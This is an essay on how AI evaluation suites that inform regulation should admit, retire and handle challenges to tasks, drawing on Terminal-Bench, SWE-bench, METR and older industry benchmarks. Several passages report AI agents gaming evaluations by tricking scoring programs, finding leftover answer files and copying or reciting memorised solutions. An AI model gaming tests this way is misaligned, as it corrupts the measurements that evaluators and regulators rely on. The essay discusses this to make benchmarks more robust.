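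Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs they do by typing commands into a computer. In its call for version 3.0, it asked for 100 tasks that resembled paid work and that the best models would solve at most 30% of the time. It ranks contributors by how many of their tasks it accepts. Contributors post an idea for approval before building the task, which saves them from building tasks that have no chance of being accepted. According to *Meta-Task* (2026), a proposal must be realistic, well specified, solvable and suitably difficult, with an outcome that a program can check. The finished task must then meet 19 further criteria.

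At Terminal-Bench, human reviewers, automatic checks and an AI judge examine each task. The team also runs the task author's solution, several leading agents, and an agent that tries to cheat. In July 2026 Terminal-Bench released 74 tasks, on which the best model scored 34%. Its sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the question of funding applies here too.

Even so, some faults got through. Terminal-Bench reports that for version 4.0, released in August, the team fixed 19 tasks and removed two that had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes more repairs to the previous generation, with fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some of those tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or computing power for valid solutions, and others had instructions that didn't match the tests.

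Inspect Evals, a public collection that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with partners, mostly takes benchmarks that others have already published. Contributors rewrite them for the institute's testing software, and reviewers compare the results with those in the original paper. This catches mistakes in the rewriting but is much less likely to catch a wrong answer in the original benchmark, because a faithful copy repeats the error and still matches the published score.

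The table compares how much each project rejected. It includes *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual test of coding agents that puts each task through four layers of review.

| Suite | Candidates | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 13,000 questions that beat the models | 2,500 | 19% |
| *SkillsBench* | 400 tasks | 87 | 22% |
| *FrontierPhysics* | 182 tasks | 56 | 31% |
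| *SaaS-Bench* | not given | not given | 45% |
| SPEC CPU 2026 | more than 70 applications | 38 | about 54% |
| *Terminal-Bench-LILT* | not given | not given | about 75% |

These figures count candidates at different stages, so the comparison is rough. But Humanity's Last Exam has the lowest acceptance rate and many known faults, which suggests that a high rejection rate is poor evidence of quality. The reasons for rejection matter more, and few projects publish them.

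### The bias from keeping what models fail

Terminal-Bench works in the open, which allowed Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, to examine the production record of version 3.0. It covers 1,081 pull requests (proposed additions or changes), 555 of which the maintainers had closed without accepting. Of the 639 tasks with test results, 125 had never had an honest pass from any agent. These looked like the hardest tasks of all, and the team asked what evidence there was that anyone could solve them:

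- in 14 tasks, the author's own solution failed;
- in eight, technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures;
- four had been passed only by tricking the scoring program;
- for 21, the record didn't show that a working solution existed.

That left 78, or 62%. Even for these the evidence is limited, since 53 depended on a single successful run of the author's solution. The record includes drafts and rejected tasks as well as the 74 in the release, so these numbers measure how much reviewers have to catch, not how faulty the published suite is.

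Reviewers couldn't have identified the bad tasks by looking for low pass rates. Tasks they rejected as ambiguous had an average pass rate of 17%, and broken or unpredictable tasks averaged 18%, similar to genuinely difficult tasks. Tasks whose scoring an agent could trick averaged 41%, so they didn't stand out either.

Admitting only the tasks that current models fail concentrates faulty tasks in a suite, because a model can hardly ever pass a task whose answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. If current models fail all 50 of these and 15% of the sound questions, the suite will contain 50 faulty questions and about 142 sound ones, making it 26% faulty. If better models fail only 5% of the sound questions, the suite will contain 50 faulty questions and about 48 sound ones, so more than half of it will be faulty even though contributors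 were as careful as before. Reviewers therefore have to become more thorough as models improve.

Luck adds a smaller distortion. If each of five models solves a task one time in five, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five fail when each tries once. The task then enters the suite as one that no model can solve, even though some of them might pass it next time.

These problems are manageable in a research benchmark, which mainly has to rank models. A harder suite does that better, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. But it would be a serious mistake to read such a score as a level of danger. Terminal-Bench reports that Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. A rule that applied to any model scoring above 60% would cover Fable 5 on the older suite and exempt it on the newer one.

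A low score can also go out of date within weeks. Terminal-Bench-Science is a related suite of 70 tasks from researchers' own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 22.4% on it, and the company's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 68.1% (Snorkel AI, *Terminal-Bench-Science*).

Worst of all, the rule removes evidence of dangerous abilities that models already have. If the owner of the ten-task suite described earlier had rejected the six routine server break-ins as too easy, the model's score would have been 25% instead of 60%, even though it could break into most ordinary servers.

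Tasks in a suite that informs regulation should therefore be chosen for the harm they represent, and should include some that current models can already do. Trial runs are still essential for finding faults, but current models shouldn't have to fail a task for it to be admitted. With this approach, some tasks will soon stop distinguishing between the best models. That matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, since a regulator mainly needs to know whether a model has reached the point where harm becomes likely.

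### What to ask of a task

The most detailed checklist for benchmarks is still *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024). It lists 46 good practices, drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. The practices include defining the ability tested, involving subject experts, reporting human performance, and giving users a way to report problems. *BetterBench* scored 24 benchmarks, giving each 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per practice. Most of the benchmarks didn't report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and outsiders couldn't easily reproduce their results.

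*BetterBench* gives credit for good practice and doesn't check tasks one by one. A benchmark could get full marks for involving experts and still have wrong answers. The government institutes' guide of July 2026 does ask evaluators to inspect individual items, but it is for people choosing among finished benchmarks. For admitting single tasks to a suite with legal consequences, eight criteria seem enough:

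1. The proposal names an ability and a harm, and explains what passing or failing would show.
2. A practitioner who didn't write the task finds it realistic.
3. At least one skilled person has solved it from the instructions alone.
4. The scoring rule accepts different valid solutions and rejects empty or dishonest ones.
5. Repeated runs give similar results, and technical breakdowns are rare.
6. The proposer has declared any interests, and no developer has had special access.
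7. The task fills a gap in the planned mix of topics.
8. Someone has agreed to maintain it.

Suppose a testing company proposes a cybersecurity task. The model gets an ordinary employee's account on a fictional firm's practice network and has four hours to obtain a file from the payroll system. The company states that the task tests whether a model can get from limited access to sensitive data without human help, and that the potential harm is theft of personal records. When reviewers ask what a failure would show, the company adds that it wouldn't prove a model safe, because a criminal working with the model might still succeed.

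A network specialist from a hospital points out that the invented firm has no security alarms, which real firms usually have, so the company adds them. Three other specialists then try the task without seeing the solution. Two of them get the file, one after five hours and the other after six, and the company extends the time limit to eight hours.

An agent instructed to cheat finds a copy of the payroll file that the set-up program left behind. The scoring rule also fails one of the successful specialists for taking a route the author hadn't thought of. The company deletes the stray copy and changes the rule to check only whether the model obtained the right file without tampering with the scoring.

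An evaluator runs four models on the task ten times each. Two nearly always succeed, one succeeds about half the time, and one never does. Only one of the 40 runs crashes. The task would probably be too easy under Terminal-Bench's target of 30%, but it stays in this suite because the suite has plenty of tasks about getting into a network and few about what an intruder does next.

The company states in its declaration of interests that it sold a similar exercise to a developer last year. A second evaluator changes the names, addresses and layout of the network and runs the models again. The developer's model does about as well as before, which suggests that it hadn't memorised the details, although it may still have been trained on the technique. The deciding body can reasonably accept the task and record the sale, or ask for a version by an author with no such ties.

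The report to members should call the models A, B, C and D. Members who work for developers might otherwise vote according to whose model passes, and even conscientious ones might find that hard to ignore. The company agrees to maintain the task for two years.

If the body approves the task, the suite's owner has to publish it in a new version. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show what evaluators must redo. If the first number changes, they must run the models again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work. If the third changes, old results still stand. Adding a task changes the first number, so a model has no score on the new version to compare with a threshold until an evaluator has run it on the new task.

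## How a task is retired and replaced

Even a carefully built suite becomes less useful over time, because models improve, answers leak and people find faults in the tasks. But removing a task can change whether legal rules apply to a model, just as adding one can. If the rules apply to models that pass at least 60% of tasks, a model that passes 12 of 20 is covered. Retiring one of the tasks it passes leaves it with 11 of 19, or 58%, and the rules no longer apply to it.

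### Four grounds for retirement

| Ground | What has gone wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models nearly always pass | Repeated runs of several models, including some near the threshold |
| Contamination | Models have met the task or its answer in training | A model recites details it could not have worked out, or does much worse on a fresh version |
| Defective scoring | The scoring rule rejects good solutions or accepts bad ones | Several specialists work through the task separately and find the same fault |
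| Loss of relevance | The task no longer represents the ability or harm it stood for | People who do the work explain what has changed |

Saturation is easy to prove but is a weak reason to drop a task from a suite with a legal threshold. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a task's power to tell the best models apart as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the task has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, so a task loses value as models pull away from it. That is true for a ranking. For a threshold, c should be the ability at which the duty begins, which need not rise every time someone releases a better model, so an easy task may stay useful for years.

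Contamination usually raises scores, so near a threshold it makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer can therefore get rid of a held-out task it dislikes by leaking the answer. A leaked task should be replaced by a new one on the same subject with the same weight, so that the developer gains nothing from the leak.

Defective scoring can make scores too high or too low. Of the reasons to retire a task, loss of relevance is the hardest to prove. For example, a practice server may run software that most companies have abandoned, but if a few hospitals still use it, experts could reasonably disagree about whether to retire the task.

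### Who wants a task kept or dropped

Developers like to keep benchmarks that make their models look good. San Joaquin and colleagues add that a benchmark's creators may also resist retiring it, since retirement can damage their reputation and waste the tools they built around the benchmark.

Developers' interests reverse near a legal threshold. A developer just above it gains from dropping a task that every model passes, and gains even more from dropping a task on which its model shows a dangerous ability that its rivals' models lack. A developer far above the threshold has little reason to care which tasks are dropped. Companies that sell tasks gain from almost any retirement, because someone has to buy a replacement.

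When a person with a stake in the outcome claims that a task is faulty or sound, the claim may still be correct, so someone without a stake should probably check the evidence.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source software projects and asks for a fix. The model succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. Researchers at Princeton published the benchmark in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a clean-up in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it in most major model releases.

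In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify, and the other 5.1% had various faults.

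That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the leading models had almost no room left to raise their scores legitimately.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could recite the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. This is strong evidence of contamination, though it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it.

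OpenAI had an interest in the result. Anthropic's models had led on SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. But OpenAI also published the evidence against its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests, so the findings don't depend on trusting the company.

Nobody had the authority to retire the benchmark for everyone. The problems are public, and OpenAI controlled only its own reports and advice. A few weeks later, METR still used scored runs from SWE-bench Verified in a study that found the projects' maintainers would not have merged many of the repairs that passed. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still lists it, using the 484 problems that work on its equipment. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI called the error rate relatively low. Someone who wants a rough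 measure of ordinary coding ability might accept an error rate that would be too high for telling two leading models apart.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, also failed. Its 731 public tasks were longer and more realistic. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents and a researcher had judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate team of engineers found 249.

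If 30% of the tasks were broken and the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of this copying.

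### matrix300 and TPC-D

Older consortia could retire a task with more authority because they owned their suites and published the official results.

One of the ten programs in SPEC's first processor suite, from 1989, was matrix300, which multiplied large tables of numbers and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, an improved IBM compiler rearranged the work in that line and made the program nine times as fast. The overall score was a geometric mean of ten ratios, so this change could raise it by a factor of 9^(1/10), or about 25%, although the processor was the same and most other programs gained little. SPEC left matrix300 out of its next suite, in 1992.

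The compiler's method was legitimate and helps with real calculations of the same kind. The problem was the task, which made a tenth of the suite depend on one narrow optimization.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium of computer and database companies, had a similar problem with TPC-D, a test it introduced in 1995 to measure how fast a database answers complicated business questions, such as which products earned the most in each region. Companies knew the general form of the test's 17 questions in advance, and by the late 1990s database products could calculate the answers beforehand and store them, which turned a long search into a quick lookup. One of the main scores used a geometric mean of 19 timings, for the 17 questions and two updates, so cutting a single timing from 1,000 seconds to one would raise that score by a factor of 1,000^(1/19), or about 44%.

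The council replaced TPC-D in 1999 with two tests. TPC-H represented unplanned questions, and its rules kept companies from storing the answers. TPC-R represented regular reports and allowed stored answers, since a company that repeats the same question has good reason to store the result. Few companies published results for TPC-R, and the council retired it in 2005.

Stored answers resemble contamination, so the TPC's two tests may help in judging contaminated tasks. A model that has memorised a standard way into a common type of server can still break into thousands of real ones, whereas memorising the password to one practice server shows no such ability. Before retiring a contaminated task, a deciding body should find out which of these the model has learned.

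### A framework for retiring benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified's users had no agreed procedure for retiring it. San Joaquin and colleagues had proposed one in 2025, with three phases.

1. Assessment. Someone regularly checks the benchmark against seven criteria. Two are saturation and contamination. Two more, statistical bias and wrong labels, are forms of defective scoring. The other three are kinds of lost relevance: the task is obsolete, its assumptions no longer hold, or the meaning of its terms has drifted. The assessor then chooses between repairing part of the benchmark and retiring all of it.
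2. Reporting. The assessor publishes the reasons, the evidence, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to read old results. Researchers can still get access to the retired version.
3. Notification. The notice appears wherever the benchmark first did, with a visible mark like the one on a retracted scientific article. Users who rely on the scores for critical decisions hear directly.

A government agency or industry panel can start the process if the benchmark's creators have disappeared or refuse to do so. In that case, there should be an appeals process with a named contact and a deadline, and independent experts should review the decision. The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office could keep a list of retired benchmarks and require developers to update their documentation by a set date.

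The assessment phase would have worked well for SWE-bench Verified, where the slow rise in scores was a visible warning. The framework usually favours repair when data has leaked or a limited number of labels are wrong. Repair would have removed the 82 faulty problems and left 418, but only 56 of these would have come from the group that o3 couldn't reliably solve. The repaired benchmark would have been nearly saturated, so full retirement was the right choice for comparing leading models.

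The reporting phase works less well because it calls for an alternative, if one exists, without requiring anyone to put that alternative through the same assessment. The paper's imaginary report retires part of the original SWE-bench and recommends SWE-bench Verified in its place. OpenAI later made the same kind of mistake with SWE-Bench Pro. A deciding body should audit a replacement before announcing it.

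The imaginary report's six months' notice is also too long for a suite with legal consequences, because a regulator would spend that time classifying models with tasks that everyone knows are broken. The report declares old results invalid for comparison, but a regulator must also decide what happens to the models that those results brought under the rules.

### How often to review a suite

ANSI offers standards bodies three timetables for maintaining a standard. Under periodic maintenance, the body reviews the whole standard within five years and then revises, reaffirms or withdraws it. Under continuous maintenance, anyone can propose a change at any time, and the body handles proposals on a published schedule. Stabilized maintenance allows ten years between reviews, but only for mature technology and never for health or safety standards. ANSI can also withdraw its approval for cause before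 a review is due, for example if a standard has become contrary to the public interest.

Continuous maintenance suits an AI suite best. The quarterly updates that Hassabis suggested needn't replace every task. If reviewers accept 22% of candidates, as in *SkillsBench*, replacing a whole 200-task suite would take about 900 candidates every quarter, while replacing a tenth would take about 90. The body could review the whole suite each quarter and remove only the tasks that meet one of the four grounds.

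Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of creating a useful new task rises ever faster as models improve, because fewer people can write one. They also argue that private owners will spend too little on new tasks, since most of the benefit goes to others. They assume the rising cost rather than derive it from their model, but it fits what has happened to tests of long tasks.

### METR's move to harder tasks

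METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest.

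Five weeks later, the new suite was nearly saturated too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, nobody could say whether a legal duty that began at 24 hours would apply to the model.

In November, METR added harder tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues expect to take people far longer than those in the original suite (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The length of the tasks that the best models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The update also included work that calls for judgement, such as designing evaluations that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to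 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models came closer to producing useful ones than those of a year earlier. People still have to design the replacement tasks, but OpenAI's second audit suggests that AI agents can already do much of the checking.

Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, as Faisal points out. Measuring them would be expensive, since timing two specialists on each of 40 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Estimated human times matter a good deal for a fixed threshold. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that these estimates hardly affected the measured speed of progress, but a plausible systematic error in them could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or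 too short.

### Moving a threshold to new tasks

When the tasks change, a threshold of 60% no longer means what it did. Designers of school examinations have the same problem when they write a new paper each year, and one of their simpler methods would work for an AI suite. An evaluator runs the old and new suites on the same set of models, in the same weeks and with the same scaffold. An old score x then corresponds to a new score

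y = Ax + B,

where A is the standard deviation of the new scores divided by that of the old ones, and B is the new mean minus A times the old mean.

Suppose the old scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new scores have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. Then A = 15/10 = 1.5 and B = 30 − 1.5 × 50 = −45. The old threshold of 60 becomes 1.5 × 60 − 45 = 45. Each threshold is one standard deviation above the mean of its own set of scores, so its position relative to the models' scores is unchanged.

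In METR's January update, for example, OpenAI's o3 went from a time horizon of 94 minutes on the old suite to 121 on the new one. A rule for models with a time horizon of at least two hours would have begun to apply to o3 only because METR changed the tasks. METR lists old and new figures for seven models. Applying the formula to the logarithms of these figures, because time horizons grow by doubling, raises the threshold from 120 minutes to about 146. The rule then still excludes o3 and still covers GPT-5, which moved from 138 minutes to 214.

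Seven models are too few for a legal decision. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.9 between old and new scores, and the means and deviations in the example above, the new threshold of 45 has a standard error of about two points under the usual formula. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is more than four points. The true error would be larger because models from the same developer resemble each other and are not 20 independent cases. Eight quarterly conversions with an error of two points each would produce a combined error of nearly six points after two years, so the evaluator should also compare each new suite directly with a much older one.

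Re-estimating older models after a suite's tasks change requires access to those models. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A suite's owner should keep a reference set of models that no company can withdraw, including some that anyone can download.

The method fails when the new tasks measure a different ability. The formula can't detect this because it uses only means and standard deviations, so it would convert a score for attacking websites into a score for designing evaluations. Evaluators can detect it by checking the correlation between old and new scores and which reference models cross the threshold after the conversion. If six of 20 models cross it, the new suite is measuring something else. METR's longer software tasks could probably share a scale with its older ones, but its judgement tasks need a separate scale.

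A straight line can also be the wrong shape. If most old scores are close to 100%, their spread is a poor measure of real differences between the models. Units can also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. With enough models, an evaluator could fit a curve instead.

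When no conversion works, whoever set the original threshold should set a new one from evidence about harm. The committee that chose the new tasks shouldn't make that decision by default.

### Suspension before retirement

A deciding body could let its staff suspend a task within days and decide later whether to retire it. If an answer leaks two months before the next vote, evaluators shouldn't have to keep counting the task until then. A suspension also leaves time to check whether the fault is real. If it isn't, the body can reinstate the task without issuing a new version of the suite.

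Suspending a task has its own risk, because it changes scores before anyone has tested the evidence. A developer could report a fault shortly before its model's assessment and escape the rules for long enough to release the model. Temporary measures also tend to last, particularly when nobody wants to reopen an argument. A 30-day limit would help. The task would then return unless the body voted to retire it or to extend the suspension, which it could do only once. Leaked tasks are an exception because they can't become secret again, so staff should immediately replace them with reserve tasks of the same kind.

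It is harder to say whether the body should apply a stricter test when removing a task would take a model out of regulation. The argument for a stricter test is that a mistaken exemption could expose many people to harm, while a few more months of unnecessary testing costs a developer money. Developers also have the strongest motive to complain in these cases.

However, who benefits from removing a task has no bearing on whether the task is broken. A company can fairly object to a legal duty that rests on a scoring error, and its objection would be even stronger if the body had demanded less proof of errors that lowered its score than of errors that raised it. A stricter test would also force members to find out whose model passes the task before they vote, which anonymous reports are meant to prevent. Over several years, the suite would accumulate doubtful tasks that nobody could remove.

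It would be better to separate the decision to retire a task from the decision about whether a model stays covered. The body should require the same proof of contamination or defective scoring whatever the legal effect of retiring the task. But a model that the rules already cover should stay covered until an evaluator has run it on a replacement task. In the example at the start of this section, the model drops to 11 of 19 when the faulty task is retired. If it passes the replacement, it has 12 of 20 and stays covered. If it fails, it has 11 of 20 and is no longer covered. The evaluator should have to finish within a quarter, so that a slow replacement doesn't leave the model covered permanently.

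A stricter rule makes sense for saturation and loss of relevance, because these grounds depend more on judgement and rarely need urgent action. For them, the body could require a majority of the members who don't work for developers, on top of its normal vote. Developers could still argue that a task is too easy or out of date, but they would have to persuade people who gain nothing from a lower score.

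## How a task is challenged, including one that must stay secret

A deciding body usually learns that a task is faulty from a complaint. It may come from a developer whose model is close to a threshold or from a scientist with no stake in the result, and the body needs a way to handle both. A challenge is a formal claim that a task is faulty or unfair, or that the body was wrong to admit or retire it. An appeal disputes the body's ruling on a challenge.

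### What the rules have to settle

In the payroll task described earlier, a model starts with an ordinary employee's account and tries to get a file from the payroll system. Suppose a developer whose model passed complains that the practice network makes this too easy, because it contains an administrator's password that no real company would leave unprotected. Before anyone examines the network, the suite's rules must settle six points:

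- who may bring a challenge;
- on what grounds;
- with what evidence;
- who rules on it, and who hears an appeal;
- how long each step may take;
- whether the task counts towards scores in the meantime.

Whether a challenged task counts before the ruling can matter more than the ruling itself. If a task stopped counting as soon as someone challenged it, developers could misuse challenges to escape the rules, as they could with suspensions. Suppose the rules apply to models that pass at least 60% of 200 tasks, and a developer's model passes 124, or 62%. If the developer challenged 11 of the tasks its model passed, the score would fall to 113 out of 189, or 59.8%. But if every task counted until the final ruling, a model could come under the rules because of a task that everyone agrees is faulty.

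The Open Group, which certifies that products meet its software standards, publishes the errors it acknowledges in its test suites and usually fixes them in a later release. The maintainers of an AI evaluation suite could publish a similar list and calculate each model's score with and without the disputed tasks. A dispute would need a quick ruling only if the two scores fell on different sides of the threshold.

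### Appeals about procedure

ANSI requires every standards body it accredits to have an appeals process. According to ANSI's *Appeals 2023* (2023), a set of training slides, ANSI normally won't hear a case until the standards body has heard it, unless the body denied someone the right to appeal. Whoever hears the appeal must be impartial, which in practice means a panel other than the committee that voted.

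The person appealing has to show that the decision harmed them. They must appeal an action within a reasonable time, but under the wording ANSI adopted in the 2000s, they can appeal a failure to act at any time. A standards body may charge a fee if it sets a reasonable amount in advance and has a way to reduce or waive it.

These appeals are about procedure, although a standards body can choose to hear others. A procedural complaint can be that a technical issue didn't get due process. If a network specialist reports the unprotected password and the committee approves the payroll task without answering her, she can win an appeal. If the committee replies that real administrators are careless too, she will probably lose, even if most specialists would find that reply weak. The panel decides whether the committee dealt with her point, and leaves the committee to judge whether the task is realistic.

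Some standards bodies are stricter about appeals. AAMI, which writes standards for medical devices, doesn't accept a simple error or omission as grounds for a procedural appeal. The appellant must have a direct and material interest and show that their right to due process was compromised.

These limits are reasonable because a small appeals panel can't be expert in every subject, and the losing side would otherwise try to rerun every vote. But a wrong answer key is a simple error, and most of the known faults in Humanity's Last Exam are errors of this kind. If a suite allowed only procedural appeals, its organizers could follow every rule and still keep the wrong answers.

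### Reopening the technical question

An IETF participant can appeal because a working group ignored their view or made a technical choice that seriously endangers the quality of its work. The appeal goes first to the group's chair, then to the director who supervises that area, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, whose decision on the technical merits is final. People have two months to start an appeal, but the rules deliberately set no fixed deadline for answering one.

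That works when engineers can wait for the document. Jakarta EE, a set of specifications for business software in Java, has a procedure closer to what an AI suite needs, because people can challenge individual tests. A company must pass every test to call its product compatible, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, warns that an unresolved challenge might keep a product off the market.

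Under Jakarta EE's rules, only an organisation building a product can challenge a test. It may argue that the test conflicts with the written specification, demands more than the specification does, depends on one company's product, or checks something that nobody can properly build. It has to identify the exact test and version, explain the correct behaviour, and supply any logs that help. The specification's maintainers then decide, ideally within two weeks. If they agree that the test is wrong, they immediately release a new version of the test suite without it. A company that thinks the maintainers ignored the procedure can appeal to a higher committee, which considers only that question.

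These technical challenges are manageable because the specification overrides the tests. The judges can compare a test with the specification without asking whether the requirement was wise. An AI suite could use each proposer's written rationale in the same way. If the rationale for the payroll task includes "a network with ordinary security", a reviewer can check whether an unprotected password fits that description.

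Two features of the Jakarta rules would be dangerous in a suite with a legal threshold. If the maintainers can't agree for a long time, the default is to exclude the test. The maintainers also don't always keep to the timetable. Jakarta EE (2026) recorded in its committee's March minutes that two specifications had challenges more than two weeks old with no response, and that the committee was discussing automatic acceptance. An Eclipse Foundation template already lets a project accept a challenge automatically after a set time. Automatic acceptance protects a software company from a maintainer who never replies, but an AI developer could file 50 challenges at once and win any that the reviewers didn't reach.

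### SPEC's ruling on Intel's results

A sound task can still produce a misleading score. In early 2024, SPEC added a notice to more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors, mostly from the Sapphire Rapids generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

One program in SPEC's 2017 suite converts documents from one format to another. SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of the program's code and data to speed it up in a way that would help few other programs. SPEC's rules require an optimisation to benefit a wider class of work than the suite itself.

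ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected HPE server with a Dell server that had newer, slightly faster Intel chips and a later compiler without the trick. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs and clearly slower on the disputed one. The site estimated that the trick had raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage. The overall score is a geometric mean of ten ratios, so even a 5% rise would require that one program to run about 1.63 times as fast (1.05¹⁰).

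TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the finding to an internal audit. SPEC also has a regular review, in which committee members normally spend two weeks checking new results before publication. The chair assigns a main reviewer, who shouldn't work for a company that supplied technology affecting the score. If the committee votes that a result breaks the rules, the company that submitted it can appeal to the steering committee and then to the board, and both can reopen the technical question. The burden shifts on appeal, because the first committee votes on a motion to reject the result, while the steering committee votes on a motion to accept it, which needs more than two-thirds to pass.

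When a published result breaks the rules, SPEC normally replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant. In this case it left the results in its database for historical reference, with the notice attached, and stopped publishing new ones that used the trick. It still publishes results from later versions of Intel's compiler, including one dated December 2025 (SPEC, 2025).

The ruling clearly identified the fault, but by then Intel had already removed the trick from its compiler and buyers had been comparing the affected servers for a year or more. A regulator would need an answer before it classified a model. The case also suggests that an AI suite should let people challenge a result separately from a task. If one developer has trained its model on a narrow trick for the payroll task, retiring the task would be unfair to the other developers, whose results on it are still informative.

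### A secret test that anyone may inspect

SPEC's reviewers could examine the program and the compiler settings, but many AI tasks must stay secret, either because models would learn the answers or because the content is hazardous. American schools offer an unusual precedent for letting the public check secret test questions.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of schoolchildren across the United States. Its governing board has the final say on every question. The board has 25 voting members in fixed categories, including three teachers, three testing experts, two parents and one business representative. The National Assessment Governing Board's *The NAEP Law* (2002) gives parents and other members of the public access to the complete current tests within 45 days of a written request. They must read the questions in a secure place and may not copy or remove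 them. Anyone who knowingly discloses a question without authorisation risks a fine or a felony charge.

Anyone can then send the board a written complaint, which it must forward to federal and local education officials within 30 days. The board reviews the complaint, changes the question if necessary, and replies within 30 days of acting. The law sets no deadline for the review, so a complaint could wait indefinitely. State and local officials also have the right to review questions and help consider complaints about them.

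The US Code's *National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2020) has the same provisions. It is hard to establish how often people use them, because the Secretary of Education must send Congress a summary of all complaints, but the law doesn't require anyone to report the number of inspections. The right to inspect may still have some effect if question writers know that a parent could read their work.

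An AI suite couldn't copy this system directly. The law bars the federal government from using NAEP to reward or punish students, teachers, schools or school districts, so a visitor gains little from remembering a question. An AI developer could gain a great deal from remembered tasks, and could send someone posing as an ordinary member of the public. The suite could let people inspect tasks in a secure room if they declared their ties to developers, accepted legal penalties for disclosure and saw only a few tasks each. The room would also need a computer for running tasks that involve software.

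### Open procedures and closed tasks

Esposito and Zhang distinguish two kinds of openness that debates about secrecy often mix up. Item-level transparency means publishing the tasks. Procedural transparency means publishing who runs the suite, how people write and check tasks, how they test for contamination, and when they retire a task. Esposito and Zhang argue that the two have opposite effects on a suite's validity, which they model roughly as

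B′ = (1 − δ)B + A.

B is the suite's validity now, and B′ is its validity in the next period. The share lost between periods, δ, grows as models improve and developers learn about the tasks. A is the validity the owner adds through new work. Publishing tasks raises δ. Publishing procedures makes the owner more accountable, which raises A.

Suppose B is 100, δ is 0.2 and A is 15. Validity then falls to 95. If publishing the tasks raises δ to 0.5, validity falls to 65. If publishing the procedures raises A to 20, validity stays at 100. These numbers are invented, and Esposito and Zhang assumed the directions of the effects when they built the model.

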